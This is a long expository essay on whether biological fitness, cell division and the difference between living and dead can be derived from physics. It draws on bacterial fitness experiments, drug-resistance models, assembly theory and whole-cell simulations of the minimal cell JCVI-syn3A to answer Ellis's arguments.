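In the first set of experiments, reported in *Fitness as a function of β-galactosidase activity in Escherichia coli*, Dean, Dykhuizen and Hartl (1986) varied the enzyme that splits lactose into simpler sugars. They moved different versions of its gene into the same strain, so that the bacteria differed in little else. To measure the enzyme's activity, they broke the cells open and timed how fast the extract split lactose. To measure fitness, they put two strains into one chemostat, one of them resistant to a virus. Twice a day they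 spread samples on plates with and without the virus and counted the colonies. The slope of ln(*A*/*B*) against time gave *s*. For a strain with 1.1 percent of normal enzyme activity, *s* was −0.066 per hour, so in one day the ratio of its numbers to its competitor's fell to about a fifth of its starting value.

They derived the expected curve from the flux formula that Kacser and Burns had used to explain dominance. If *a* is the enzyme's activity and *R* is the sum of the reciprocals of all the other activities, the flux is proportional to 1/(1/*a* + *R*), which equals (1/*R*) × *a*/(*a* + 1/*R*). Assuming that growth is proportional to flux, they expected

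growth rate = *G* × *a*/(*a* + *Q*)

and fitted *G* and *Q* to the measurements. With activity and growth both expressed as percentages of normal, *G* is 100.6 and *Q* is 0.28.

| Enzyme activity | Measured growth rate | Growth rate on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 136% | 100.6% | 100.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 100.3% |
| 75% | 98.9% | 100.2% |
| 5.3% | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| 1.1% | 79.8% | 80.2% |

*Q* is the activity at which growth is half its maximum. Normal bacteria have about 350 times that activity, so they could lose most of it and grow almost as fast. The curve fits the two weakest enzymes well but is less accurate near normal activity. The strains with 75 and 136 percent of normal activity differed from the normal strain in growth by roughly ten times as much as the curve implies. However, these differences were small, and the lactose measurements could not reliably distinguish these two strains'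 enzymes from the normal one.

In *Metabolic flux and fitness*, Dykhuizen, Dean and Hartl (1987) compared this enzyme with the permease, the membrane pump that brings lactose into the cell. They calculated a control coefficient for each, which is the percentage change in fitness for a 1 percent change in activity. It was 0.018 for the enzyme and 0.551 for the permease, so a 10 percent loss of activity would reduce a cell's fitness by about 0.2 percent for the enzyme and 5.5 percent for the permease. They predicted that selection in nature acts less effectively on variants of the enzyme's gene than on variants of the permease's gene. In a related study, Dean, Dykhuizen and Hartl tested 25 variants of the enzyme and found no detectable effect on fitness for 21 of them. The smallest effect they could detect was about 0.4 percent per generation.

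Dykhuizen and Dean were later part of a team that used the same theory to predict the outcome of selection. *An integrative approach to understanding microbial diversity* describes how the team calculated the growth of two strains, whose permeases preferred different sugars, on mixtures of those sugars. The model predicted that the strains would coexist only if lactulose, one of the sugars, made up about 72 to 80 percent of the mixture. Experiments confirmed this range.

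In the enzyme study, the researchers measured activities and growth rates, derived the shape of the curve from chemical kinetics, and fitted two constants. They did not calculate any enzyme's activity from the positions of its atoms.

### Drug resistance from the properties of one enzyme

A model of antibiotic resistance is based more directly on the properties of molecules. The drug trimethoprim blocks dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that *E. coli* needs to make the building blocks of DNA. Three well-known resistance mutations can occur in 2³ = 8 combinations. Rodrigues and colleagues (2016), in *Biophysical principles predict fitness landscapes of drug resistance*, studied all eight, as well as DHFR from two other species of bacteria. They measured how well each form of the enzyme works, how tightly it binds the drug, how stable its folded shape is and how much of it a cell contains.

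The model has two equations, which Rodrigues and Shakhnovich (2019), in *Evolutionary dynamics determines adaptation to inactivation of an essential gene*, set out. Let *v*₀ be the enzyme's efficiency times its amount, relative to the normal enzyme. At a drug concentration *c* outside the cell, the flux and the growth rate, also relative to normal, are

*v* = *v*₀/(1 + *αc*/*K*ᵢ) and growth = *v*/(*B* + *v*).

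*K*ᵢ is the drug concentration inside the cell that halves the enzyme's activity. The ratio of drug inside the cell to drug outside, *α*, is 0.1. The second equation has the same form as the curve for lactose. The researchers found *B* by fitting it to the ordinary strain's growth at several drug concentrations. They could then predict a mutant's growth from measurements on its enzyme.

Setting growth to half its drug-free value and solving for *c* gives a mutant's resistance:

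*c*(half) = (*K*ᵢ/*α*)(1 + *v*₀/*B*).

A mutation that weakens the drug's binding to the enzyme raises *K*ᵢ but tends to lower *v*₀ by making the enzyme less efficient. Rodrigues and colleagues found that this trade-off limits resistance. They could predict resistance accurately only by combining the molecular properties. The formula implies that when *v*₀ is much larger than *B*, resistance is nearly proportional to the amount of enzyme. The team confirmed this by changing the levels of proteins that help DHFR fold or that destroy it.

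Rodrigues and Shakhnovich then tested the model on a harder case. They disabled DHFR by replacing an amino acid that it needs to work, and kept the bacteria alive on a nutrient supplement. A robot halved the supplement whenever a culture grew fast enough. In three of the six populations that started with glycine at that position, a new mutation replaced it with cysteine, and the bacteria no longer needed the supplement. Compared with the normal enzyme, the cysteine enzyme has about 0.2 percent of the efficiency and binds the drug 18,000 times more weakly.

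The model predicted from these properties that growth would be about 30 percent of the normal rate. When the researchers put the same mutation into an ordinary strain, it grew at 85 percent. They call this "fair agreement", which overstates the match, but the model correctly predicted that a cell could survive with such a poor enzyme. One possible reason for the error is that the model doesn't account for cells adjusting their DHFR production to their needs.

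Their data also allow a check on the predicted resistance. Growth of the ordinary strain halves at 0.7 micrograms of drug per milliliter, which corresponds to a *B* of about 0.004. The formula then predicts about 70 micrograms per milliliter for the cysteine mutant, close to the measured 77. The match may be partly luck, because the extra flux needed to explain growth at 85 percent would raise the prediction to more than 300.

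Most of the populations that adapted in this experiment never repaired DHFR. Instead, they lost two other genes, which let them survive on very little supplement, though they still needed some. Many mutations can disable a gene but very few can restore a particular amino acid, so gene loss was more common even though it led to lower fitness than repair. Nobody could have predicted this from the properties of DHFR alone.

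Models that cover more of the cell need more fitted parameters. *The genetic landscape of a metabolic interaction* models DHFR together with a second enzyme, with eight parameters fitted to 114 growth measurements. According to *Chaperonin recognition of protein dynamics drives drug resistance*, the supply of a chaperonin, a protein that helps others fold, also shapes the fitness landscape of DHFR. Fitness can depend on competitors too. In *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous*, mutants competed with their ancestor and were sampled about every hour. Their advantage changed with time and with which type was more common, apparently because the two types altered their shared medium in different ways. A landscape that assigns each genotype one fixed fitness is therefore an approximation, and a physical account of fitness has to include the other organisms and the medium.

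These experiments count against Ellis's claim that the concept of fitness blocks any derivation. In a chemostat, fitness is the slope of a line through cell counts. The researchers calculated it from reaction rates, binding constants and concentrations, none of which is defined in terms of fitness. However, they had to know which enzyme mattered and to fit the constants *Q* and *B*, which summarize how the rest of the cell uses what the enzyme makes. A full derivation would also need a physical model of those reactions in the rest of the cell.

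### Fitness as a kind of energy

In Sella and Hirsh (2005), *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, fitness enters an equation that looks like physics. They drew "a precise mathematical analogy" between certain models of evolution and thermodynamics. Suppose that mutations are so rare that one type has normally taken over a population of *N* individuals before the next mutation appears. In a simple model, one individual at a time reproduces, and its offspring replaces an individual picked at random. A single mutant that is *r* times as fit as the others then takes over with probability

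(1 − 1/*r*)/(1 − 1/*r*ᴺ).

A mutant with a 0.1 percent advantage in a population of 2,001 has a 1 in 866 chance of taking over the population. A mutation back to the less fit type has only a 1 in 6,390 chance. If mutations in both directions are equally frequent, the population spends 7.4 times as long with the fitter type, a ratio equal to 1.001 to the power 2,000. In general, the time a population of size *N* spends with a type of fitness *f* is proportional to *f* to the power *N* − 1, or e^((*N* − 1) ln *f*).

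Boltzmann's rule makes the probability of a physical state proportional to e^(−energy/*kT*). The two formulas match if −ln *f* replaces energy and *N* − 1 replaces 1/*kT*. *On the application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (Barton and Coe, 2009) describes a similar match for Sewall Wright's older formula for allele frequencies, with 2*N* as the inverse temperature. A small population behaves like a hot gas because random fluctuations often carry it away from the best state.

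The mathematics carries over, but the physical quantities do not. Warming a flask of bacteria doesn't reduce their number, and −ln *f* is not an energy in joules. The formula for the lac repressor, by contrast, contains a real binding energy and temperature. Sella and Hirsh's result is a consequence law, which takes fitness as given. It makes precise Luu and Meißner's suggestion that organisms minimize energy in a complex space, but only if "energy" means the negative logarithm of fitness.

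### The heat released by self-replication

Real heat enters in a result by the physicist Jeremy England. A microscopic process that releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T* is e^(*Q*/*kT*) times as likely as its exact reverse. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, which a journal published in 2013, applied this relation to anything that copies itself. Suppose that each replicator makes copies at the rate *g* and falls apart into its original ingredients at the rate *δ*. Let Δ*q* be the heat released per copy and Δ*s* the change in internal entropy, in units of *k*. Then

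Δ*q*/*kT* + Δ*s* ≥ ln(*g*/*δ*).

Fast copying and durability both raise the minimum. In one of England's examples, an RNA molecule can double in about an hour and its bonds last about four years. The ratio of these times is 35,000, so the left side must be at least 10.5. DNA lasts perhaps 30 million years, so at the same copying speed the minimum would be 26. England estimated that a dividing *E. coli* releases less than six times the minimum heat for its growth rate, entropy and durability.

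Replicators of very different designs can satisfy England's bound, and it does not predict which of them will arise or which will outcompete the others. It takes the growth rate, which for a microbe is its fitness, as an input. The bound allows a replicator that releases more heat to grow faster, but does not require it to. England also notes that an atom-by-atom description of a system does not identify a "self" that replicates, so someone has to define which arrangements count as copies.

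Other researchers disagree about how much of the argument holds. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) reports that some consider England's generalized second law unnecessary, because the usual accounting for open systems already covers such cases. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives England's general relation from deterministic laws of motion. But *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024) argues that the application to replicators fails, because thermodynamics does not allow a replicator to both grow and decay in the way the bound assumes.

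A simple chemical model shows the difficulty. The exact reverse of copying is a reaction in which one copy takes another apart, and its rate depends on the number of pairs of copies. England's *δ* is the rate of a different reaction, in which single copies fall apart. A better catalyst could speed up copying and its exact reverse without affecting *δ* or releasing more heat per copy. The ratio *g*/*δ* would then rise while the left side of the inequality stayed the same.

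*Natural Selection as a Process That Increases Metabolic Entropy Production* (2026) links heat to selection more directly. In its model, strains compete for a nutrient in a chemostat. Selection favors strains that take up the nutrient faster, so less of it remains unused and metabolism produces entropy at a higher rate. The proof assumes that all strains produce about the same entropy per unit of nutrient, and it does not cover the chemostat's total entropy production.

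### Measuring selection in molecules

The chemist Leroy Cronin and colleagues including Sara Walker claim that instruments can detect the effects of selection on molecules. Their assembly theory starts with the assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build an object from basic parts when anything already made can be reused. The word BANANA has an index of 4: B and A make BA, N and A make NA, BA and NA make BANA, and adding NA again completes the word. Adding one letter at a time would take five steps. For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds.

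In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, they combined the index *a* of each kind of object in a sample with its number of copies *n*. With *N* objects in total, the "assembly" of the sample is

*A* = Σ e^*a*(*n* − 1)/*N*.

An object that occurs only once adds nothing, because a single complicated object could have arisen by chance. *The Free-Market Algorithm* (2026) summarizes the theory's main claim that undirected physics cannot produce many copies of an object with a high index, so producing them requires selection. The best-known evidence is from 2021, when Cronin's group used a mass spectrometer, which breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces, to estimate the index of about a hundred molecules. In their tests, only samples from living things or their products contained molecules with an index above about 15.

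In 2024 the mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues calculated the index for clusters of atoms that occur in minerals and found values above that threshold, with no life involved. Walker, Cronin and two coauthors replied that the threshold applies to indices measured by experiment. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) defends the theory similarly. It explains that the index came from working backward from what a mass spectrometer can measure, whereas the length of the shortest program that produces an object is generally uncomputable. This answers Hazen's calculation only in part, because if an instrument found such clusters in large numbers, either the threshold or the inference to selection would have to change.

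Hector Zenil's group raised a different objection in 2024, arguing that the index is a version of the compression that shrinks computer files by storing repeated passages once, and that it explains neither selection nor evolution. Defenders of the theory answered with examples in which the index differs from several standard compression measures. *Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (April 2026) narrows the disagreement by proving that, for strings of symbols, the index equals the size of the smallest set of rules that generates the string, a quantity already known from research on compression. The index can therefore differ from the output of a particular compression program and still be a measure of compression. The paper also proves that computing the index is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, so no known method computes it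 quickly for every long string.

The argument continued through 2026. *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem* (August 2026) cites a new formal treatment of assembly theory and a paper in which Zenil's group calls the theory redundant.

The assembly index has a short physical definition, and chemists can estimate it for small molecules, but it doesn't measure fitness. A working DHFR enzyme has nearly the same index as one disabled by a single amino acid change, though only the working enzyme keeps a cell alive. Assembly theory also uses "selection" more broadly than biology does, since a chemist who makes a complicated drug in bulk produces the same signal as natural selection does. A high index may be good evidence that something other than random joining took place, but it doesn't show that organisms competed or what they competed for.

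### Chance and replayed evolution

Ellis's remaining argument about selection concerns history and draws on the biologist Ernst Mayr, who described evolution as a two-step process. Chance dominates the production of genetic variation, but selection is "an anti-chance process". Ellis concludes that physics cannot predict either step, even in principle. When biologists call mutations random, they mainly mean that mutations occur whether or not they would be useful. Such mutations can still have ordinary physical causes. A mutation caused by quantum chance is also part of the physical history once it has happened, like the damage from Ellis's cosmic rays.

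An experiment by Richard Lenski shows more clearly what depends on the past. In 1988 he started 12 populations of *E. coli* from one ancestor and fed them a little glucose. The medium also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot take up when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to live on the citrate, and by 2008 none of the others had.

Lenski's group had frozen samples of this population along the way, so Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski could rerun its evolution from different points, using more than 3,000 cultures. Citrate use evolved again 17 times, and only in cultures that started from generation 20,000 or later. Earlier mutations had apparently made the change more likely. In 2012 the group found that the decisive step occurred when a cell copied a stretch of DNA, which placed the gene for a citrate transporter next to a switch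 that is active when oxygen is present.

The outcome depends on the conditions as well as on history. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* in media that selected directly for citrate use, and the ability evolved dozens of times, in some cases within about 12 generations. The long wait in Lenski's flasks therefore doesn't show that the change is always rare.

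The replays show that nobody could have predicted from the ancestor alone which population would evolve citrate use, or when, but this is compatible with fitness having a physical basis. A frozen cell carries its history only as a physical state, mainly its DNA sequence, and that state was enough to make a revived culture more likely to evolve citrate use. Given the altered DNA and the medium, chemistry explains why the new cells grow on citrate and the old ones do not.

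### Uses that nobody can list in advance

In *No Entailing Laws, but Enablement in the Evolution of the Biosphere* (2012), Giuseppe Longo, Maël Montévil and Stuart Kauffman made the more radical claim that biologists cannot specify all the states a system could be in. Physicists do this before applying a law that leads from one state to the next. They argue that the variables that matter in biology include the uses of an organism's parts, which nobody can list in advance.

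Kauffman's everyday example is a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a can of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish, and no rule generates the complete list of its uses. His biological example is the swim bladder, which many fish use to control their depth. He traces it to the lungs of earlier fish. Once swim bladders existed, a worm could evolve to live only inside them, although selection had favored the bladder because it helped fish float, not because it could house worms. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman say that the bladder "enables" the worm's way of life without causing it. They conclude that if such possibilities keep appearing and nobody can state them beforehand, no law entails the course of evolution.

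One objection is that the physical states do not need updating. The possible positions and momenta of the atoms in a fish and a worm were the same before either existed, and a new use picks out a new group of these states. Kauffman also uses the term "adjacent possible" for the set of things that become reachable when something new appears. *The Free-Market Algorithm* describes this as a growing space of states, since each new molecule can take part in further reactions. The set of molecules that one more reaction can reach does grow, but the set of chemically possible molecules stays the same.

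Kauffman points out that only a minute fraction of this larger set will ever exist, since there are about 10²⁶⁰ possible proteins with 200 amino acids. This explains why history matters so much in biology. But the phrase "all chains of 200 amino acids" still specifies the whole set.

Longo and his coauthors could correctly answer that a list of atomic arrangements does not include their uses, which counts against derivation. Someone who knew every atom in an early fish might never think to ask whether a worm could live in its descendants' swim bladders. Palessandro describes an exhaustive search for finite systems that would find such a variable, but nobody could carry it out for a system the size of a fish.

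A use can still be defined physically once somebody has noticed it. To test whether a worm depends on swim bladders, a biologist can compare how many offspring it leaves with and without them, and a physicist could in principle calculate the same difference from the atoms of the worm, the fish and the water. If Longo, Montévil and Kauffman are right, nobody can complete the list of such definitions, because evolution will keep producing new variables that need defining. Even so, each definition could be correct, and the physical history of the fish and the worm could determine every value in it.

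## Simulating a minimal cell

If a cell's molecules determine what the cell does, someone who knew enough about them should be able to calculate how it grows and divides. The chemist Zaida Luthey-Schulten and her group at the University of Illinois have come closest, with a bacterium whose genome other researchers had cut to little more than the genes it needs to live.

### A bacterium with 493 genes

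Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute synthesized the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats, and removed genes that it could do without in the laboratory. One result was JCVI-syn3A, a cell with a single ring of DNA. The ring has 543,000 base pairs, less than an eighth as many as *E. coli* has, and 493 genes, 452 of which code for proteins. The cell is about 0.4 micrometers across, and a population doubles in about 105 minutes in a rich medium.

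Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) report in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell* that the functions of 87 of the protein-coding genes are unclear. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* identified 30 genes that are essential to the bacterium but whose role is unclear. Any model built from known reactions leaves out whatever these genes do.

Some of the missing knowledge is about how the cell divides. JCVI-syn3A is a version of an earlier minimal cell, syn3.0, to which genes for normal division were added, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Scientists develop most complete whole-cell computer simulation model of cell to date* (2022). In 2021 James Pelletier and colleagues found that the cell needs seven of these genes together to divide normally. Two were known division genes, but nobody knew exactly what the other five did.

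### Different equations for different molecules

The 2022 model treats small molecules, such as sugars and the building blocks of DNA, as smooth concentrations. For each concentration *c*,

d*c*/d*t* = (total rate of the reactions that make it) − (total rate of the reactions that use it).

This would not work for messenger RNA. The cell has only about 200 of these molecules at a time, fewer than one per gene on average, so chance matters. For genes and their products, the model uses the chemical master equation, which gives the probability *P* of each possible list of molecule counts *x*:

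d*P*(*x*)/d*t* = Σ [*a*ᵣ(*x* − *s*ᵣ) *P*(*x* − *s*ᵣ) − *a*ᵣ(*x*) *P*(*x*)].

The sum runs over all reactions *r*. Each reaction changes the counts by *s*ᵣ and occurs at a rate *a*ᵣ that depends on the current counts. The first term covers ways of arriving at *x*, and the second covers ways of leaving it. There are too many possible lists of counts to calculate the probability of each, so the computer simulates one cell at a time. It draws a random waiting time, picks a reaction with probability proportional to its rate, updates the counts and repeats. The two parts of the model exchange results once per simulated second.

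This version assumes that the cell's contents are well mixed. Thornburg and colleagues also built a spatial version, which divides the space in and around the cell into 262,144 cubes, each 8 nanometers wide. Large molecules hop at random between neighboring cubes and can react only when they are in the same cube. The well-mixed version took about four hours to simulate a whole cell cycle, and the team ran it for 207 cells. The spatial version took eight to ten hours to simulate the first 20 minutes of the cycle, so they ran it for eight cells.

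The group's next model followed cells through space for the whole cycle, including division (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026, *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*). It represents the chromosome as a chain of about 54,000 beads, each standing for ten base pairs. Every bead moves according to the equation for Brownian motion,

*γ* d**r**/d*t* = −∇*U* + **R**(*t*),

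where **r** is its position, *γ* the friction of the surrounding fluid and *U* the energy of stretching, bending and collision. **R** is a random force that represents the impacts of water molecules. According to the Center for Quantitative Cell Biology's *QCB team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026), each of the 50 simulated cells took four to six days on two graphics processors.

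Ellis describes the impacts of water molecules as a "molecular storm" and argues that cells select useful motions from it to meet their needs, and that the initial data therefore do not determine what happens. The model represents this storm with the term **R**, whose average strength follows from the temperature and the friction. No term in the equation represents what the cell needs. The simulated cells differ by chance, but they still grow and copy their DNA.

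### Predictions and measurements

| Quantity | Model | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, 2022 | 97 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Doubling time, 2026 | 105 minutes | 105 minutes |
| Average half-life of messenger RNA, 2022 | 1.97 minutes | 2 minutes, in a related species |
| Starting points of DNA copying per end point, 2022 | At most 2 | More than 3 |
| Starting points of DNA copying per end point, 2026 | 1.28 | About 1.2 |

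The last two rows show how far cells have got in copying their DNA, because a partly copied chromosome has two copies of the starting point but only one of the end point. The agreement improved between 2022 and 2026 partly because the measurement method changed from amplifying selected stretches of DNA to sequencing.

The 97-minute doubling time excludes 33 of the 207 simulated cells, which ran out of a molecule they needed and stopped growing. Thornburg and colleagues suggest that real cultures may also contain unhealthy cells, which would make the measured doubling time of 105 minutes longer than that of healthy cells. This can explain the difference only if unhealthy cells are rarer in cultures than in the model. If a fraction *f* of cells fail in each generation, every cycle multiplies the population by 2(1 − *f*). At the simulated failure rate of 33/207, a population with a 97-minute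 cell cycle would take about 129 minutes to double. A failure rate of about 5 percent would give the measured 105 minutes.

### Where the numbers came from

Thornburg and colleagues call a behavior emergent if it arises from the simulation and they did not impose it. Applying that standard requires knowing what they built into the model.

| Origin | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Physical theory | Random thermal forces on DNA; the relation between a cell's surface and its volume |
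| Measured in JCVI-syn3A | DNA sequence, most protein counts, positions of ribosomes, types of lipid |
| Borrowed from other organisms | Most reaction rates, concentrations of small molecules, speed of DNA copying |
| Set by the modelers | Some enzyme counts, a force that separates the chromosomes, the shape of the dividing cell |

The borrowed numbers affect the main results. The team raised the count of the enzyme that limits how fast the simulated cell breaks down sugar from the measured 227 copies to 775, to match its concentration in *E. coli*. They also raised the counts of two enzymes that were limiting membrane lipid production, with good reason, because the measuring method tends to miss proteins of this kind. But lipid supply helps determine how fast the membrane grows, and the model's doubling time is the time the membrane takes to double. The agreement with experiment is therefore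 weaker evidence than if the team had used only the measured counts.

Other results follow partly from how the model was set up. The model assigns higher copying rates to genes whose proteins are common in the real cell, so it is less surprising that most protein counts roughly double in each cycle. *Abundant positively-charged proteins underlie JCVI-Syn3A’s expanded nucleoid and ribosome distribution* makes a similar criticism of two physical models of the cell's interior. Their builders put the ribosomes where microscope images showed them and fitted the DNA into the remaining space, so the DNA was bound to spread through the whole cell.

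The 2026 model needed an artificial force of about 12 piconewtons to pull the two new chromosomes apart. Maytin, Gilbert and Luthey-Schulten (2026), in *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, tried to do without it. In bacteria, protein complexes called SMC attach to DNA and pull it into loops. If *N* complexes each reel in *v* base pairs per second and stay attached for *τ* seconds, then for a chromosome of *L* base pairs

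loop coverage = *Nvτ*/*L*

is roughly the fraction of the chromosome in loops. The earlier model had 50 complexes, a speed of 500 base pairs per second and an attachment time of only 4 seconds, which gives a coverage of 0.18. With longer attachment times, most simulations with a coverage above 1 separated their chromosomes without the artificial force.

Loop formation can therefore separate the chromosomes in the model, but nobody has measured *v* or *τ* in this bacterium. With *v* at 100 base pairs per second, the speed at which the model copies DNA, the chromosomes did not separate within one cycle, even with 50 complexes that stayed attached for 200 seconds. Loop formation also squeezed the simulated DNA into a smaller space than microscope images show. To counter this, Maytin and colleagues tripled the thickness of the DNA during part of each step, but they suspect that the model needs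 electrical repulsion instead. The chromosomes could also separate without this correction.

These models test whether known molecular processes are enough to produce a cell's behavior. So far, the results support this for growth and DNA copying, but not for division. Most of the reaction rates come from experiments, so the models do not derive the cell from particle physics.

Ellis accepts that simulations can provide a dictionary, but says that it links biology to computers, which are engineered systems, and not to physics. He confuses the computer that does the calculation with what the calculation describes. The input is a list of molecules, positions and reaction rates in a bacterium, and a different computer, or a person working by hand with random numbers and enough time, would get the same kind of result.

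### The cell as a collection of atoms

A simulation that started from the forces between atoms would not need most of the borrowed rates. In 2023 Jan Stevens, Siewert-Jan Marrink and colleagues assembled a molecular model of the whole of JCVI-syn3A. Its about 560 million beads, each standing for several atoms, represent more than six billion atoms. They built a starting state but did not simulate the cell's life.

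*Compartment-guided assembly of large-scale molecular models with Bentopy* describes a smaller 2026 version, half as wide as a typical cell. It contains 7,193 proteins, 554 RNA structures and 34,693 small molecules, limited to kinds for which chemists had already worked out how the beads should interact.

The length of the cell cycle is a greater obstacle than the size of the cell. Simulating a 105-minute cycle with time steps as short as those in the ion-channel simulations would take about 3 × 10¹⁸ steps. Even at a million steps per second, which no computer approaches for a system of this size, the calculation would take 100,000 years.

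### From a protein's sequence to its shape

Researchers have calculated from forces how single proteins fold. In the 1950s and 1960s Christian Anfinsen showed that an enzyme unfolded by chemicals can refold by itself once they are removed, so its amino acid sequence and the surrounding water are enough to determine its shape. In 2011 Kresten Lindorff-Larsen, David Shaw and colleagues simulated the folding of 12 small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids. They used the same force formulas for all of them and simulated each protein with the water around it for between 0.1 and 1 millisecond. The proteins repeatedly folded into shapes close to those measured in experiments, although the program did not contain those shapes.

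As with the ion channels, the force formulas came partly from experiments, but nobody had adjusted them to give the right shape for each protein. So the result is close to a derivation, at least for small proteins that fold quickly. Many proteins are much larger and take seconds or minutes to fold, which is far too long for this method.

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape without simulating how it folds. John Jumper and colleagues described its second version in 2021. Given an amino acid sequence, it first collects similar sequences from other organisms. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often favors a matching change in the other, so the two positions tend to change together over evolution. A neural network combines these patterns with what it has learned from known structures to predict the position of each atom. In a 2020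 contest on structures that had not yet been published, its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 0.1 nanometers, less than the width of an atom.

AlphaFold learned from decades of experiments. The National Academies' *Physics of Life* (2022) counts more than 170,000 structures in the public archive on which such programs rely. According to the report, a random chain of amino acids usually gets stuck in one of many poor arrangements because many of the amino acids compete for the same neighbors, but evolution has selected rare sequences that fold reliably. AlphaFold's training data therefore reflect natural selection as well as physics, and its accuracy falls when it can find fewer than about 30 related sequences.

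Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill showed in 2025 that a program can learn the shapes without learning the forces. They tested AlphaFold 3 and similar programs, which also predict where small molecules bind. When they replaced the amino acids that hold a molecule in its binding pocket, the programs often still put the molecule there, even when the new amino acids were bulky enough to fill the pocket.

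AlphaFold nevertheless shows that people can have an accurate, usable map without deriving it from physics. The second version contains roughly 90 million adjustable numbers, few enough to store on a phone, though nobody could read them as a definition. It also maps one physical description of a protein, its amino acid sequence, to another, the positions of its atoms. It doesn't identify what the protein is for.

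### Learned models of motion and of cells

Proteins also change shape as they work. BioEmu, a model that Sarah Lewis, Frank Noé and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2025, generates a protein's different shapes in about the proportions in which they occur. They trained it on predicted structures, more than 200 milliseconds of simulated motion and about half a million measurements of protein stability. It can produce thousands of shapes per hour on one graphics processor.

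BioEmu's errors in the energy difference between shapes are around 1 kilocalorie per mole, or 1.7 *kT* at room temperature. Because proportions depend exponentially on energy, this error changes the predicted ratio of two shapes by a factor of about five. BioEmu also does not predict how quickly a protein changes shape, so it could not supply the reaction rates that the cell model takes from other sources.

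Learned models of whole cells have had less success. Several groups have trained neural networks on the RNA of millions of cells, hoping to predict how a cell responds to changes in its genes. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven such models on human leukemia cells in which experimenters had switched on 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models learned from the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the remaining pairs.

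The researchers compared the seven models with a method that adds the logarithms of the two genes' effects. If gene A doubles the amount of some RNA and gene B triples it, the method predicts a sixfold increase. All seven models made larger errors than this method, even though it cannot represent any interaction between the genes. For single genes that the models had not seen, none did consistently better than simple linear formulas or the average response.

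Later in the same debate, the Arc Institute, a research organization in California, reported that its model State, trained on data from more than 100 million genetically altered or drug-treated cells, beat simple baselines on large data sets. Even a perfect version of such a model would predict only amounts of RNA. To tell whether a cell divides or dies, someone would still have to define division and death in terms of those amounts.

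### When the program counts a cell as divided

In Luthey-Schulten's models, division depends on geometry. When a sphere doubles in volume, its surface grows by a factor of 2^(2/3), or 1.59. Two daughter cells of the original size need twice the original surface. The membrane therefore has to grow by another 26 percent while the volume stays the same. A sphere cannot have that much surface for its volume, so the cell has to change shape.

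The 2022 program starts division when the cell's volume has doubled and ends it when the surface area has doubled. It does not model the proteins that pinch the cell in two. Maytin and colleagues likewise assume that the cell is a sphere for the first 65 minutes and then two overlapping spheres, which move apart until they separate at 105 minutes.

The modelers wrote this rule, and it has two roles. It tests whether a cell has divided, and this test is entirely physical. One could improve it by requiring that the membrane enclose two separate spaces, each with a complete chromosome, which a computer can check from the positions of the molecules. But the rule also makes the simulated cell divide, in place of a mechanism that biologists do not fully understand. The simulation therefore shows that division can be defined physically, but it does not derive division from the cell's molecules.

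Maytin and colleagues defined chromosome separation in a similar way. A bead of DNA counts as separated if no bead of the other chromosome lies within 30 nanometers. They found that whenever more than 70 percent of the beads in a simulation had separated by 60 minutes, the chromosomes went on to separate fully. People chose the 30-nanometer distance, but the 70 percent threshold came from the simulations.

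### "Alive" and "dead" in physical terms

The 33 simulated cells that stopped growing provide a test of Ellis's claim that physics cannot express the difference between being alive and being dead. They ran out of phosphoenolpyruvate, or PEP, which the cell makes from glucose and also needs to bring more glucose in. Each glucose molecule costs one PEP to import and yields two. If the cell imports glucose at a rate *J* and its other reactions use PEP at a rate *U*, then, ignoring delays,

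d(PEP)/d*t* = 2*J* − *J* − *U* = *J* − *U*.

If *U* stays above *J*, the PEP supply runs down. The cell needs PEP to import glucose and glucose to make PEP, so once PEP runs out, the cell never recovers.

Ellis argues that metabolic cycles cannot be reduced to physics because their loops do not follow from the interactions of protons and electrons. In the model, however, both the PEP loop and its failure follow from the individual reactions. When Thornburg and colleagues added a gene for an enzyme that processes glucose without PEP, the simulated cells recovered. They had not yet tried this in living bacteria.

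The team called the failed cells "unhealthy", not dead, and the program contained no rule for death. But the example suggests that a cell is dead when it can no longer return to a state in which it grows. In 2024 Yusuke Himeoka, Shuhei Horiguchi and Tetsuya Kobayashi developed a mathematical version of this idea. They start with a set of reference states that count as living. A state is dead if no permitted change in the cell's enzyme activities could bring the cell back to any of them. For simple models of metabolism, they could calculate the boundary between dead states and the rest.

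Microbiologists use a similar test when they spread bacteria on a plate and count those that form colonies as alive. In physical terms, a bacterium is alive if it would have a reasonable chance of dividing in at least one of a specified set of environments. This definition works for frozen organisms, which are a problem for definitions based on low entropy. A frozen bacterium is alive if it would grow after thawing, and dead if ice has torn its membrane beyond repair.

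The result of the test depends on the chosen environments. If they include a technician who injects PEP, the failed cells in the simulation count as alive, and if they include a machine that can rearrange atoms at will, nothing counts as dead. The test also gives the wrong answer for mules and red blood cells, which can be alive but unable to reproduce, so they need a different reference state, such as continued metabolism. Biologists choose the environments and the reference state, and the laws of physics do not favor one choice over another. Ellis is right to that extent, but his stronger claim, that physical terms cannot capture the difference between living and dead at all, fails for a bacterium in a specified set of environments.

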